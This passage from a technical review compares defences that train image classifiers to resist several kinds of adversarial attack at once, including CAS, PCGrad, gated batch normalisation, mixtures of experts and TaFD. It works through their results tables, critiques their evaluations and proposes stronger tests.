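
where H is the matrix of second derivatives of R, which describes its curvature. Wang and colleagues assume that Δ points directly against the training attack's own gradient. The first term is then −‖∇R‖ ‖Δ‖ cos ψ, where ψ is the angle between that gradient and the average gradient ∇R. The second term is at most ½λ‖Δ‖², where λ is the largest eigenvalue of H, meaning the curvature in the direction where the loss bends most sharply. To this order of approximation, the average loss therefore falls as long as

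‖Δ‖ < 2‖∇R‖ cos ψ / λ and ψ is below 90 degrees

In the earlier example, the average gradient is (1.5, 1), and its length is 1.80. Attack A's gradient is well aligned with it (cosine 0.94), so training on A can move the weights by up to 1.70 if λ is 2, but only 0.34 if λ is 10. Attack B's gradient is 101 degrees from the average, so the bound allows no training on B alone.

Staying within the limit is sufficient but not necessary, because the loss may bend less along the actual path than in the worst direction. The limit also shrinks as the average gradient does, so it is strictest for a joint network that has nearly finished training. Wang and colleagues identify drift as the main reason long separate runs fail, and attribute the drift mainly to gradient conflict. They suggest ways to estimate the angle and the curvature but report no measured angles, so the bound shows only how conflict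 could cause the damage.

### Learning which attack to train on next

Wang and colleagues' own method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), still trains on one attack at a time, but it switches often and learns which attacks are worth using. It treats the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must discover which slot machines pay best while playing them. Each attack corresponds to a machine, and its reward is the improvement in robustness from training on it.

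The first part of the payoff is how fast the attack's own loss has been falling over its most recent uses, measured by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the loss. Using logarithms keeps attacks with large losses from dominating. The second part estimates how training on the attack affects the other attacks' losses. Suppose the loss under fog falls from 2.0 to 1.8 between two uses of fog, and four of the ten training steps in that interval used blur. CAS credits blur with four tenths of ln(2.0/1.8), or 0.042, multiplied by the weight assigned to fog. If the fog loss had risen, blur would have received a penalty. This estimate is rough, because a different attack in the interval may have caused the whole change.

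CAS then gives each attack v a score of

exp(αR_v) + √(2 ln N / N_v)

where R_v is the payoff, N is the total number of choices so far, N_v is the number of times CAS has chosen that attack, and α is usually 10. The second term favours neglected attacks. After 2,000 choices, it is 0.87 for an attack used 20 times and 0.28 for one used 200 times. CAS picks each attack with a probability proportional to its score times its assigned weight.

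Wang and colleagues also prove that this kind of random sampling converges, but their proof assumes strongly convex losses and a shrinking learning rate, and neither assumption holds for the networks they train.

### The comparison over 21 attacks

Wang and colleagues compared six fine-tuning methods, including PCGrad, plain averaging and CAS, on three l_p attacks, 17 semantic attacks and a perceptual attack, which they count as semantic. They started with networks that already resisted one kind of l_p noise and fine-tuned them for ten epochs. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they gave each l_p attack a weight of 6 and each other attack a weight of 1, so the two groups counted equally in the overall score. On SVHN, they gave the heavy weights to snow, blur and fog. The table gives means over five runs.

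| Robust accuracy, % | CIFAR-10, l_p | CIFAR-10, semantic | CIFAR-10, overall | CIFAR-100, overall | SVHN, overall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.1 | 35.9 | 33.5 | 16.6 | 40.2 | – |
| Fixed order | 54.0 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 27.1 | 53.0 | 2,375 |
| Random sampling | 53.8 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 52.9 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 27.6 | 56.3 | 2,391 |
| Averaging | 53.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 27.4 | 56.3 | 47,241 |
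| PCGrad | 53.8 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |
| CAS | 52.9 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |

PCGrad, which removes conflicts between gradients, achieved higher overall accuracy than plain averaging, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 (52.07% against 51.46%), 0.7 on CIFAR-100 and 1.3 on SVHN. These differences are several times larger than random variation between runs would explain, so the gain is probably real. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, PCGrad's mean score was also higher against both groups of attacks. But its gain on CIFAR-10 is small compared with the 18 points that plain averaging had already added.

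CAS came within 0.3 points of PCGrad on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and scored slightly higher on SVHN, in about a twentieth of the time. It computes the gradient of only one attack per step, while PCGrad computes all 21. Removing the part of the payoff that tracks effects on other attacks lowered CAS's overall score by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on SVHN. On MultiRobustBench, CAS scored slightly lower than MNG but used a twelfth of the computation.

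The comparison has two weaknesses as a test of gradient conflict. It includes no specialists, so we can't tell how much negative transfer there was to remove. Also, with 21 attacks, PCGrad does not guarantee a step free of conflict. Kurin and colleagues show that with more than two tasks, PCGrad amounts to a partly random reweighting of the losses, because it applies the projections in random order. PCGrad's small gain could come from the new weights or the randomness rather than less conflict.

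Wang and colleagues also added the semantic attacks to CAS in groups of three, while keeping the l_p attacks in training. As the number of attacks grew, l_p robustness declined slightly but steadily while overall robustness rose. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks also slightly reduced robustness to two other groups of semantic attacks. These declines are more direct evidence of negative transfer than the fine-tuning matrix, because the network keeps training on the earlier attacks. They are also much smaller than the effect in the matrix.

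### Changing the weights

Wang and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different weights for the l_p attacks, keeping the weight of each semantic attack at 1. The last column is the unweighted mean of the two group scores, so that the rows can be compared.

| Weight of each l_p attack | No attack, % | l_p, % | Semantic, % | Mean of the two groups, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 50.4 | 53.0 | 51.7 |
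| 3 | 84.8 | 52.6 | 52.5 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 85.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| 12 | 84.5 | 53.2 | 49.2 | 51.2 |

Increasing the l_p weight from 1 to 12 raised l_p accuracy by 2.8 points and lowered semantic accuracy by 3.8. Most of the l_p gain came from the increase from 1 to 3, which added 2.2 points and lowered semantic accuracy by only 0.4. Going from 6 to 12 added just 0.3 points of l_p accuracy and lowered semantic accuracy by 1.5.

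With a weight of 3, CAS's mean over the two groups is 52.5%, higher than PCGrad's 52.1% in the main comparison. Changing the weight therefore improved CAS by more than the gap between the two methods. PCGrad might also do better with other weights, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

The sweep does not measure gradient conflict directly, because a weight in CAS also affects how often the network trains on an attack. Before the payoffs adjust the probabilities, raising the l_p weight from 1 to 12 cuts the semantic attacks' share of training steps from 86% to 33%. Some of the lost semantic accuracy may come from this reduced training. Semantic accuracy fell by less than four points despite this large cut, which suggests that defences against the two groups of attacks have much in common.

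### The case for plain averaging

Research on ordinary multi-task networks gives further reason to doubt that gradient surgery removes a major obstacle. Kurin and colleagues compared PCGrad and several similar methods with unitary scalarization, which adds the task losses with equal weights. They tested the methods on overlapping pairs of handwritten digits, 40 facial attributes, street scenes and robot control. With standard techniques such as weight decay, dropout and early stopping, none of the specialised methods consistently beat the plain sum. On the face dataset, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum.

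Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialised methods help mainly by reducing overfitting. On the face dataset without regularisation, training on the plain sum of the losses quickly brought every task's training loss close to its minimum, so conflict between tasks was not preventing optimisation. The specialised methods delayed overfitting much as weight decay does. Tramèr and Boneh's joint networks had a similar problem, since they fitted their training images perfectly but did worse than the specialist networks on new ones.

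They also tested GradDrop, which randomly removes entries of the tasks' gradients to reduce disagreement over sign. A version that ignored the signs and dropped gradients at random performed about as well on the face dataset. If the benefit had come from resolving conflict, ignoring the signs should have removed it.

Kurin and colleagues also cite concurrent work by Xin and colleagues, who argue that an ordinary sum with tuned weights can match the specialised methods. The weight sweep in CAS is consistent with this. But none of these benchmarks involves adversarial training, and Kurin and colleagues do not rule out settings in which the plain sum performs worse. PCGrad's small but consistent lead over averaging in Wang and colleagues' comparison may be such a case, or better regularisation might close the gap.

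### Penalising sensitivity to every attack

Another approach penalises how much each attack changes the network's output, instead of modifying the gradients. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time and fine-tunes the network on each. Without precautions, this fine-tuning tends to reduce robustness to the earlier attacks.

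The method comes from a bound on how much the losses under two attacks can differ. Suppose the loss changes by at most M for each unit of change in the logits, and that one attack can move a picture's logits by at most a and the other by at most b. The loss under the first attack is then within Ma of the loss on the unaltered picture, and the loss under the second is within Mb, so the two differ by at most M(a + b). The full theorem averages this over a sample of pictures and adds a term for sampling error.

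A small gap does not make a network robust, since a network that gives every image the same logits has no gap. A more useful companion result bounds the difference between the loss on unaltered images and the loss under the worse of the two attacks. A network that classifies unaltered images well and has stable logits must therefore resist both attacks.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues added a penalty on the largest l_2 change in the logits that the current attack can cause. On a sequence of attacks that included l_2 noise, smooth warps and recolouring, the penalty raised union accuracy over those three by 5.5 points compared with the same training without it. During initial training, random noise could replace the attack in the penalty and required less compute, but fine-tuning needed the adversarial version to preserve robustness.

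This gain is several times larger than PCGrad's, and it involves both l_p and semantic attacks. The two gains are not directly comparable, because sequential training leaves more forgetting to prevent and union accuracy can change more than an average. But the result shows that a method can reduce how much training on one attack harms robustness to another without reconciling parameter gradients. The method acts on the network's sensitivity to its input, as the input-gradient explanation would suggest.

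### Measuring conflict directly

Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues report cosines between the parameter gradients for l_p and semantic attacks. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured a different pair, the gradient g_c from unaltered pictures and the gradient g_a from pictures with added noise. Their measure is

μ = ‖g_c‖ ‖g_a‖ (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

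They prove an upper bound on μ that grows with the square of the noise budget, and find conflict by this measure on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with two network sizes. But μ can be positive even when the cosine is positive. Two gradients of length 2 at an angle of 60 degrees have a μ of 2, even though a small step against either gradient lowers both losses. A larger μ may therefore reflect longer gradients rather than conflict in Yu and colleagues' sense.

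Xue and colleagues' training rule does much more than remove negative cosines. If the cosine between the clean and adversarial gradients is at or below a target, usually 0.8 or 0.9, the rule adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to reach the target. For a clean gradient g_c = (1, 0), an adversarial gradient g_a = (0, 1) and a target of 0.8, the result is (1.33, 1), even though the original gradients did not conflict. If the cosine is above the target, the rule uses only the clean gradient.

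With this rule, a ResNet-18 scored 74.4% against PGD noise of 8/255, compared with 47.0% for ordinary adversarial training. The scores look suspicious, however. When the budget rose to 32/255, accuracy under PGD fell only to 70.3%, while accuracy under a targeted attack that searches for the smallest successful change fell from 68.6% to 40.4%. Gradient masking may explain why PGD gained so little from four times the budget.

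Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ExGrad*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same pair of gradients. They take a small trial step along each gradient, rather than comparing angles, measure how much the step improves the network's margin on attacked pictures, and then restore the weights. They use these measurements to calculate the best combination of the clean gradient, the adversarial gradient and a second adversarial gradient computed at slightly worsened weights. The best combination usually subtracts some of the clean gradient, but the final step still usually lowers the clean loss because the adversarial gradients partly point in the same direction as the clean one.

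On CIFAR-100, a moderate version of this rule raised ordinary accuracy by 3.8 points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8 points over a strong baseline. Stronger subtraction can produce misleading gains. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under PGD from 56.5% to 59.2% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 51.3% to 50.0%.

One rule adds the clean gradient and the other subtracts it, yet both papers report gains, so the angle between two gradients is a poor guide to which combination will help. Researchers could test l_p and semantic attacks more directly by taking a small trial step on noise, measuring the change in robustness to colour, restoring the weights, and then doing the same in the other direction. Repeating this throughout joint training would show when each defence harms the other, without the forgetting that complicates three-epoch runs.

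Studies of ordinary tasks suggest that gradient conflict may be common but hard to remove by changing the gradients. *PiKE* (2025) reports that task gradients often conflict in vision networks and small language models but rarely in large language models. *Recon* (2023) counted conflicts during training and found that gradient surgery made them only slightly less frequent in some cases and more frequent in others. It instead finds the parameters that contribute most to the conflict and gives each task its own copy.

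## Experiments that give each kind of attack its own parameters

Giving each attack its own weights has removed only part of the negative transfer, although it should remove all of it if the cause is two defences competing for the same weights. TaFD, the most direct attempt for noise and colour, scores about six points higher than plain averaging on CIFAR-100, but its robustness to l_infinity noise is still nearly half below that of a model trained against that noise alone.

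### A detector and two specialists

The simplest design is Tramèr and Boneh's rule for CIFAR-10, which chooses between two specialist networks by checking for the black edges that rotating or shifting a picture leaves. The specialists scored 82.6% against rotations and 71.0% against noise, so the pair would average 76.8%. The joint network trained with the average recipe reached 73.0%. An inherent incompatibility between the attacks can't explain the 3.8-point gap, because this simple rule would close it.

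The pair of specialists might do worse on union accuracy, which could be anywhere from 53.6% to 71.0% depending on how much their failures overlap. If the failures were independent, it would be 58.6%, compared with 65.7% for the best joint network, which mostly fails on the same pictures under both attacks.

The design also fails if the attacker combines rotation and noise. A rotated picture with added noise has black edges, so it goes to the rotation specialist, which scored 0.0% against noise. Tramèr and Boneh warn more generally that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one kind of change, may be robust to neither.

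### Separate normalisation for each attack

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, separated a much smaller part of the network, its batch normalisation. This step rescales the values in each channel of a layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Liu and colleagues found that unaltered pictures and pictures with l_1, l_2 or l_infinity noise produce different means and variances inside a network, so they gave each of these four input types its own normalisation branch and kept the convolutional weights shared.

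During training, each picture goes through the branch for its type. At test time the type is unknown, so a small gate network in each layer estimates the probability of each type and uses these probabilities to average the branches' outputs. Suppose a value of 3 becomes 1 in the branch for unaltered pictures and 0.25 in the l_infinity branch. If the gate gives the l_infinity branch a weight of 80% and the unaltered branch 20%, the output is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

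The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-20, using the strongest of several attacks for each norm.

| Robust accuracy, % | l_infinity | l_2 | l_1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for that attack | 42.1 | 51.0 | 22.3 | – |
| Average recipe | 29.2 | 59.1 | 44.9 | 28.2 |
| MSD | 38.0 | 58.9 | 43.7 | 37.9 |
| Gated batch normalisation | 49.9 | 68.9 | 57.7 | 48.7 |

Gated batch normalisation scores higher than all three specialists, but the results do not establish that it eliminates negative transfer. The l_1 specialist is a poor baseline, since it scored 70.3% under PGD and only 22.4% under a different l_1 attack, which suggests gradient masking. The gated network shows a possible sign of the same problem. The one-step fast gradient sign method cut its accuracy to 56.0%, while a ten-step version with momentum and the same budget, which should be stronger, cut it only to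 72.9%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 50.9%, but its true robustness could be lower still.

Liu and colleagues also attacked the gates by further altering adversarial pictures so that the gates would misclassify the type of noise. The first gate's accuracy on l_1 pictures fell from 85.2% to 48.2%, yet the network classified 71% to 73% of the pictures correctly, more than under ordinary PGD in any of the three norms. The extra changes probably undid some of the damage from the original attack. In another test, they computed attacks through one hand-picked branch at a time. Accuracy changed little, which they take as evidence against gradient masking.

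An independent test at almost the same budgets gave a very different result. When Xie and colleagues trained gated batch normalisation on two kinds of noise and five colour attacks, it scored 0.1% against l_infinity noise and 1.2% against l_2 noise on CIFAR-10. They attribute this to conflict in the shared convolutional weights. But plain averaging, which shares every weight, scored 26.0% and 47.5% in the same comparison, so something else must have gone wrong. The gates may be unable to cope with colour attacks, the reimplementation may have been poorly tuned, or the original tests may have missed a weakness.

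### Whole specialists behind a gate

*Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness* (Maini, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduces PROTECTOR, which resembles the detector with two specialists. One classifier identifies the type of perturbation, and the specialist for that type then labels the image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier joint training methods by more than 5% against the union of l_1, l_2 and l_infinity attacks. Maini and colleagues also report large gains on a wider set that includes spatial and recolouring attacks.

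They argue theoretically that an attacker faces a trade-off between fooling the first classifier and fooling the specialist behind it. If the noise stays recognisable, the first classifier sends the input to the specialist trained against that noise. Disguising the noise avoids this but limits how the attacker can fool the specialist. The trade-off protects the pipeline only if the disguise weakens the attack more than reaching the wrong specialist strengthens it.

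*Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compares a gated system with joint networks and specialists. Each expert is a complete ResNet-18 network. One is trained on unaltered pictures, and the others on l_2 noise, l_infinity noise, fog or snow, each at two strengths. Another ResNet-18 acts as the gate and assigns each expert a weight, and the system sums the weighted outputs. Xu and colleagues then trained the gate and the experts' last layers on attacks against the whole system, with the experts' other layers fixed. The fog and snow have fixed settings, so these tests are easier than worst-case semantic attacks.

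| Accuracy on CIFAR-10, % | Specialist | Worst-case recipe | Average recipe | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_infinity noise, PGD | 48.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 | 40.9 |
| l_2 noise, PGD | 48.0 | 37.9 | 33.6 | 47.0 |
| Fog | 88.4 | 60.8 | 59.4 | 65.2 |
| Snow | 82.7 | 53.0 | 49.6 | 62.0 |

The mixture beats both joint recipes in every row and nearly matches the l_2 specialist. But it trails the specialists by 23 points against fog and 21 against snow, even though it contains experts trained on each. Competition for weights can't explain much of this loss, because the experts share no weights and only their last layers changed. The gate must often give too much weight to the wrong experts, or the retrained last layers must have lost some of what the specialists could do.

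Xu and colleagues also trained each system without fog and snow. When these were added to training, the average recipe lost 9.3 points against l_infinity noise under PGD, the worst-case recipe lost 5.0, and the mixture lost 1.1. Under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, the mixture lost 5.1 points and the worst-case recipe lost 1.1. Separate experts therefore seem to reduce negative transfer from weather to noise, but the size of the benefit depends on the attack. The mixture is also many times larger than the networks it is compared with, and a single joint network of the same total size might close some of the gap.

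### How TaFD separates the attacks

Xie and colleagues' defence, threat-aware frequency decoupling (TaFD), first classifies each image by attack group, then processes it with convolutional weights reserved for that group.

To form the groups, TaFD measures the spectrum of each training picture and keeps a prototype for each attack, which is a running average of that attack's measurements. Each update keeps 99% of the old prototype and adds 1% of the current batch's average. Every 50 training steps, TaFD reduces the prototypes to four dimensions and clusters them into groups, which Xie and colleagues call threat domains. They use six domains for seven attacks, so two attacks share a domain and the other five have one each.

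Clustering numbers the domains arbitrarily, so domain 2 in one round could become domain 5 in the next, and its pictures would then go to different weights. TaFD prevents this by using the Hungarian algorithm to renumber the new domains so that they match the previous ones as closely as possible.

The domain classifier, a small convolutional network, learns to predict a picture's domain. TaFD needs it only at test time, because during training the attack is known and determines the route. The experts therefore never train on pictures that the classifier has misrouted.

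The routing happens in modified convolutional layers, each with one expert per domain. Such a layer converts its input into spatial frequencies and multiplies them by a mask that decides how much of each frequency the expert receives. At frequency ω, the mask for expert k is

M_k(ω) = exp(S_k(ω)) / sum over j of exp(S_j(ω))

where the scores S_k are learned combinations of ten smooth functions (Zernike polynomials) and depend on the predicted domain. With two experts and scores of 2 and 0, the masks are 0.88 and 0.12, so the first expert would receive 88% of that wave's strength and the second 12%. The layer converts the masked input back into spatial form and keeps only the output of the expert for the predicted domain. It then adds the output of an ordinary convolution, the residual path, which all domains share.

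TaFD replaces only five of ResNet-34's 33 convolutional layers, not counting shortcuts: the first layer and one at the start of each of the four stages. All attacks still share the other 28 layers and the five residual paths. Xie and colleagues object that gated batch normalisation leaves its convolutional weights subject to conflict, and the same objection therefore applies to much of TaFD.

### TaFD's scores

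On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, TaFD beats plain averaging on all seven attacks, with a mean accuracy of 31.9% versus 25.6%. On unaltered images, it scores 76.9% versus 73.5%. Against l_infinity noise, TaFD scores 13.6%, averaging 7.3% and the specialist 25.5%, so TaFD recovers about a third of the accuracy that averaging loses relative to the specialist. Against ACE, it scores 37.4%, seven points more than averaging.

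The table shows average robust accuracy for the set of seven attacks and the set of five (two kinds of noise, ACE, a smooth warp and the on-manifold attack GPGD).

| Average robust accuracy, % | Averaging, seven | MNG, seven | TaFD, seven | Averaging, five | MNG, five | TaFD, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 54.7 | 39.0 | 60.2 | 47.9 | 44.9 | 53.6 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileViT-XS | 39.4 | 42.0 | 53.3 | 38.8 | 39.7 | 50.4 |
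| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 25.6 | 22.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 | 8.7 | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileViT-XS | 17.3 | 17.9 | 26.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 | 24.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 13.5 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 14.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileViT-XS | 11.3 | 11.5 | 17.1 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 11.9 |

TaFD leads in eleven of the twelve comparisons, which is good evidence that its gain in average accuracy is real, but the gain doesn't extend to every attack. With MobileViT-XS and five attacks, TaFD is less robust than plain averaging to both kinds of noise on all three datasets. On CIFAR-100, for example, it scores 14.7% against l_infinity noise, compared with 20.8% for averaging. Large gains against ACE, warps and GPGD offset these losses.

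The exception is Tiny ImageNet with ResNet-34 and seven attacks, where TaFD trails both plain averaging and MNG. MNG does not give attacks separate parameters. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (2020), which introduced it, argues that training on randomly chosen attacks prevents overfitting to any one of them. TaFD is weak against colour attacks in this setting, scoring 5.8% against ACE compared with 12.1% for averaging. With the five-attack set, in which ACE is the only colour attack, TaFD scores 15.0% against it. An expert that shared few weights with the others should not lose so much when four more colour attacks are added to the training set.

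### What each part of TaFD contributes

Xie and colleagues removed one part of TaFD at a time on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34.

| Accuracy, % | l_infinity | l_2 | ACE | Mean of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 7.3 | 24.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 |
| TaFD with one domain for all attacks | 10.0 | 25.8 | 28.5 | 26.0 |
| TaFD without renumbering | 11.1 | 27.3 | 16.0 | 18.1 |
| TaFD without frequency processing | 15.1 | 23.6 | 34.1 | 29.4 |
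| TaFD with unrestricted masks | 15.3 | 23.8 | 35.6 | 30.3 |
| Full TaFD | 13.6 | 33.8 | 37.4 | 31.9 |

With a single domain, TaFD scores barely higher than plain averaging. A version with routing but no frequency processing scores 3.4 points higher than the single-domain version, and frequency processing adds another 2.5. Routing therefore accounts for more than half of TaFD's 6.3-point advantage over averaging. It also provides all the net gain against l_infinity noise, where the version without frequency processing scores higher than the full model.

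Frequency processing raises accuracy on l_2 noise by ten points, which accounts for more than half of its improvement to the average. The l_2 gain disappears entirely when the network learns an unrestricted value for every frequency instead of a smooth mask. Xie and colleagues suggest that the smooth masks prevent overfitting. If so, the benefit comes partly from regularisation, in addition to any separation of noise from colour.

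Going from one domain to two adds 3.7 points to the average, and going from two to six adds only 2.2 more. A seventh domain, which gives every attack its own expert, lowers the average slightly, to 31.5%. Xie and colleagues do not report which attacks the two-domain version groups together. If it separates noise attacks from colour attacks, the large first gain would be consistent with a conflict between those two groups.

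More domains also mean more weights, so some of the gain could come from extra capacity. Extra weights alone are not enough, since the version without renumbering has all six experts and scores far below plain averaging. But that version keeps changing which expert handles which attack, which would disrupt any training. A fairer control would assign attacks to the six experts at random and keep those assignments fixed. If it scored close to 31.9%, grouping by spectrum would matter little.

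### Attacking the router

Gradients can't pass through TaFD's hard choice between experts, so Xie and colleagues use a standard workaround in every attack. The network still makes the hard choice when it classifies, but they compute the attack's gradient as if the experts' outputs were smoothly blended.

They also designed an adaptive attack that tries to fool the classifier and the router together. Written as a quantity to maximise, its objective is

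classification loss + λ × domain classification loss

so a larger λ puts more effort into disguising the attack. Setting λ to zero gives the ordinary attack. As λ grew to 10, the domain classifier's accuracy on l_infinity noise and on the recolouring attack fell almost to zero. TaFD's robust accuracy did not fall for any of the seven attacks, and it rose most for the attacks whose disguise worked best.

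Xie and colleagues argue that an attack can fool the router only by taking on the spectrum of another domain, and that the expert for that domain can handle changes with that spectrum. They also acknowledge that fooling the router competes with causing misclassification, so an attack that tries to do both is worse at causing misclassification.

The competition between the attack's two goals could explain the whole result. Suppose that, in an l_2 attack, the classification loss has gradient (1, 0), the domain loss has gradient (0, 1), and λ is 10. The attack then moves along (1, 10), so a step of length 1 advances only about 0.1 in the direction that harms classification. The lightness attack ALA isolates this effect, because the router still recognised it at λ = 10 and sent most of its pictures to the same expert as before. TaFD still became more accurate against ALA, and only a weaker attack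 can explain that rise.

Some attacks did fool the router. If TaFD still classifies noise pictures as well as before when they go to the wrong expert, then either the disguised noise is weaker or the choice of expert matters little. In the second case, the experts would be less specialised than the design intends, and routing would help mainly by changing how the shared weights train.

### Tests that are missing

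Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by overriding the router, sending every attack through every expert and recording the accuracies. Large differences between experts on the same attack would show that they have specialised and that misrouting is dangerous. Small differences would show that the accuracy comes mostly from the shared layers.

The same idea gives a stronger attack. For each of the six experts, the attacker maximises the classification loss through that expert while keeping the picture in a region where the router selects that expert. The attacker then saves any picture that the complete system gets wrong. This attack uses the disguise only to reach a weak expert, whereas the combined objective rewards the disguise itself. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, would also check whether the smooth approximation of the routing gives misleading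 gradients to AutoPGD, the gradient attack that Xie and colleagues use for pixel noise.

Xie and colleagues report no union accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-34, TaFD's union accuracy cannot exceed its lowest accuracy on any single attack, 13.6%. The same ceiling is lower for plain averaging (7.3%), MNG (4.7%) and RAMP (1.8%). TaFD's union accuracy could still be well below 13.6%, because its separate experts may fail on different images, and average accuracy doesn't measure how much their failures overlap.

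The experiments also leave out pictures that carry both kinds of change. Combined attacks damaged joint networks much more than single attacks did, and hard routing adds another difficulty because it can send a picture with both a colour shift and pixel noise to only one expert. A soft gate, such as those in gated batch normalisation, MoRE and *Divided We Fall* (2025), could draw on both experts. It is unclear whether this would help, since neither expert has trained on the combination.

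An independent evaluation of TaFD would also be valuable, given how far gated batch normalisation's scores fell when other researchers tested it. Dai and colleagues published their benchmark three years before TaFD, so it has no TaFD scores.

### Experts that are not too specialised

Some newer work deliberately limits how separate the parameters are. *Robust CurveMoE* (Zhang and Wang, 2026, not the Zhang and Wang of the 2019 warp experiments) points out that an expert trained for one norm may be very weak against another. An attacker who steers an image to that expert can defeat the whole system, however well the expert resists the attacks it was trained on.

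Their method starts with an l_1 specialist with weights θ₁ and an l_infinity specialist with weights θ₂, and connects them by a curve of networks:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ₁ + 2t(1 − t) ω + t² θ₂

The network is the l_1 specialist at t = 0 and the l_infinity specialist at t = 1. At t = 0.5, its weights are a quarter θ₁, a quarter θ₂ and half ω. The method trains only ω, against l_1, l_2 and l_infinity noise at random points on the curve. Networks near each end keep more of that specialist's robustness, while l_2 robustness peaks in between.

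Zhang and Wang choose experts from this curve, but exclude any whose accuracy against its worst norm is too low. They give the experts separate weights only in the layers that most affect robustness and share the rest. Their method's union accuracy was higher than that of their strongest baseline by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 on ImageNet-100. These gains are modest, and the experiments include no semantic attacks. Experts for noise and colour could differ more than experts for two norms, which would increase both the benefit of correct routing and the harm of misrouting.

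Separate weights can also fail to specialise. *RoME*, which also deals only with l_p noise, identifies two problems with a plain mixture of experts. The experts tend to learn the same features, those common to all the attacks, and the gates route every attack in nearly the same way. Its remedy uses low-rank experts, whose weight matrices are products of two thin ones, so a rank-8 expert for a 512 × 512 matrix needs 8,192 parameters instead of 262,144. TaFD avoids identical routes during training by assigning each attack to a domain, but its objective does not require the experts to learn different features.
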